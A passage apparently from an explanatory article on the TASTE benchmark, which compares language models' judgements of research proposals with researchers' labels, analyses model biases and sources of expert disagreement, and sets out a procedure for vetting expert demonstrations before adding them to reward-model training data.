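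These filters, extended to pairs of proposals on different questions, produced a benchmark of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule did allow only 150 minutes for each set of 15 proposals, so experts with more time might agree more often.

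The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. A model could disagree with the researchers because its judgement is poor or because it is better than all of theirs. Anthropic uses agreement with people as its main metric because nobody knows which proposals are best.

Errors by the models caused at least some of the disagreement. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should at least show it every pair in both orders.

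Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

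The right response depends on the reason. Rereading can resolve a misunderstanding, and an experiment can test a factual expectation. If people want different things, more evidence will not resolve the disagreement, so the developers have to decide what the true reward should represent.

For a demonstration with a low learned score, a workable procedure is:

1. Check the real results of the expert's work and the policy's, if they are available.
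2. Otherwise, give several judges the full context and both pieces of work, without saying who produced which. Have them score the work separately and state their confidence.
3. Ask the expert to explain the choice in writing, and give the judges that explanation along with an equally detailed case for the policy's choice.
4. Let the judges discuss the two, revise their scores and record why they still disagree.

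Asking for the explanation only after the judges have given their first scores shows whether they missed something. If a fact they could not see before changes their minds, the original raters probably missed it too, and other demonstrations of the same kind may be scored too low.

If the judges confidently prefer the expert's work, developers can add the pair to the reward model's training data. If they find a mistake in the demonstration, it should no longer count as expert work, but developers can still use it to test whether the reward model recognises that mistake. If they consider the two equally good, the reward model should score them about the same. If they remain divided, it is best to leave the pair out of training until an experiment or a later result settles the comparison.
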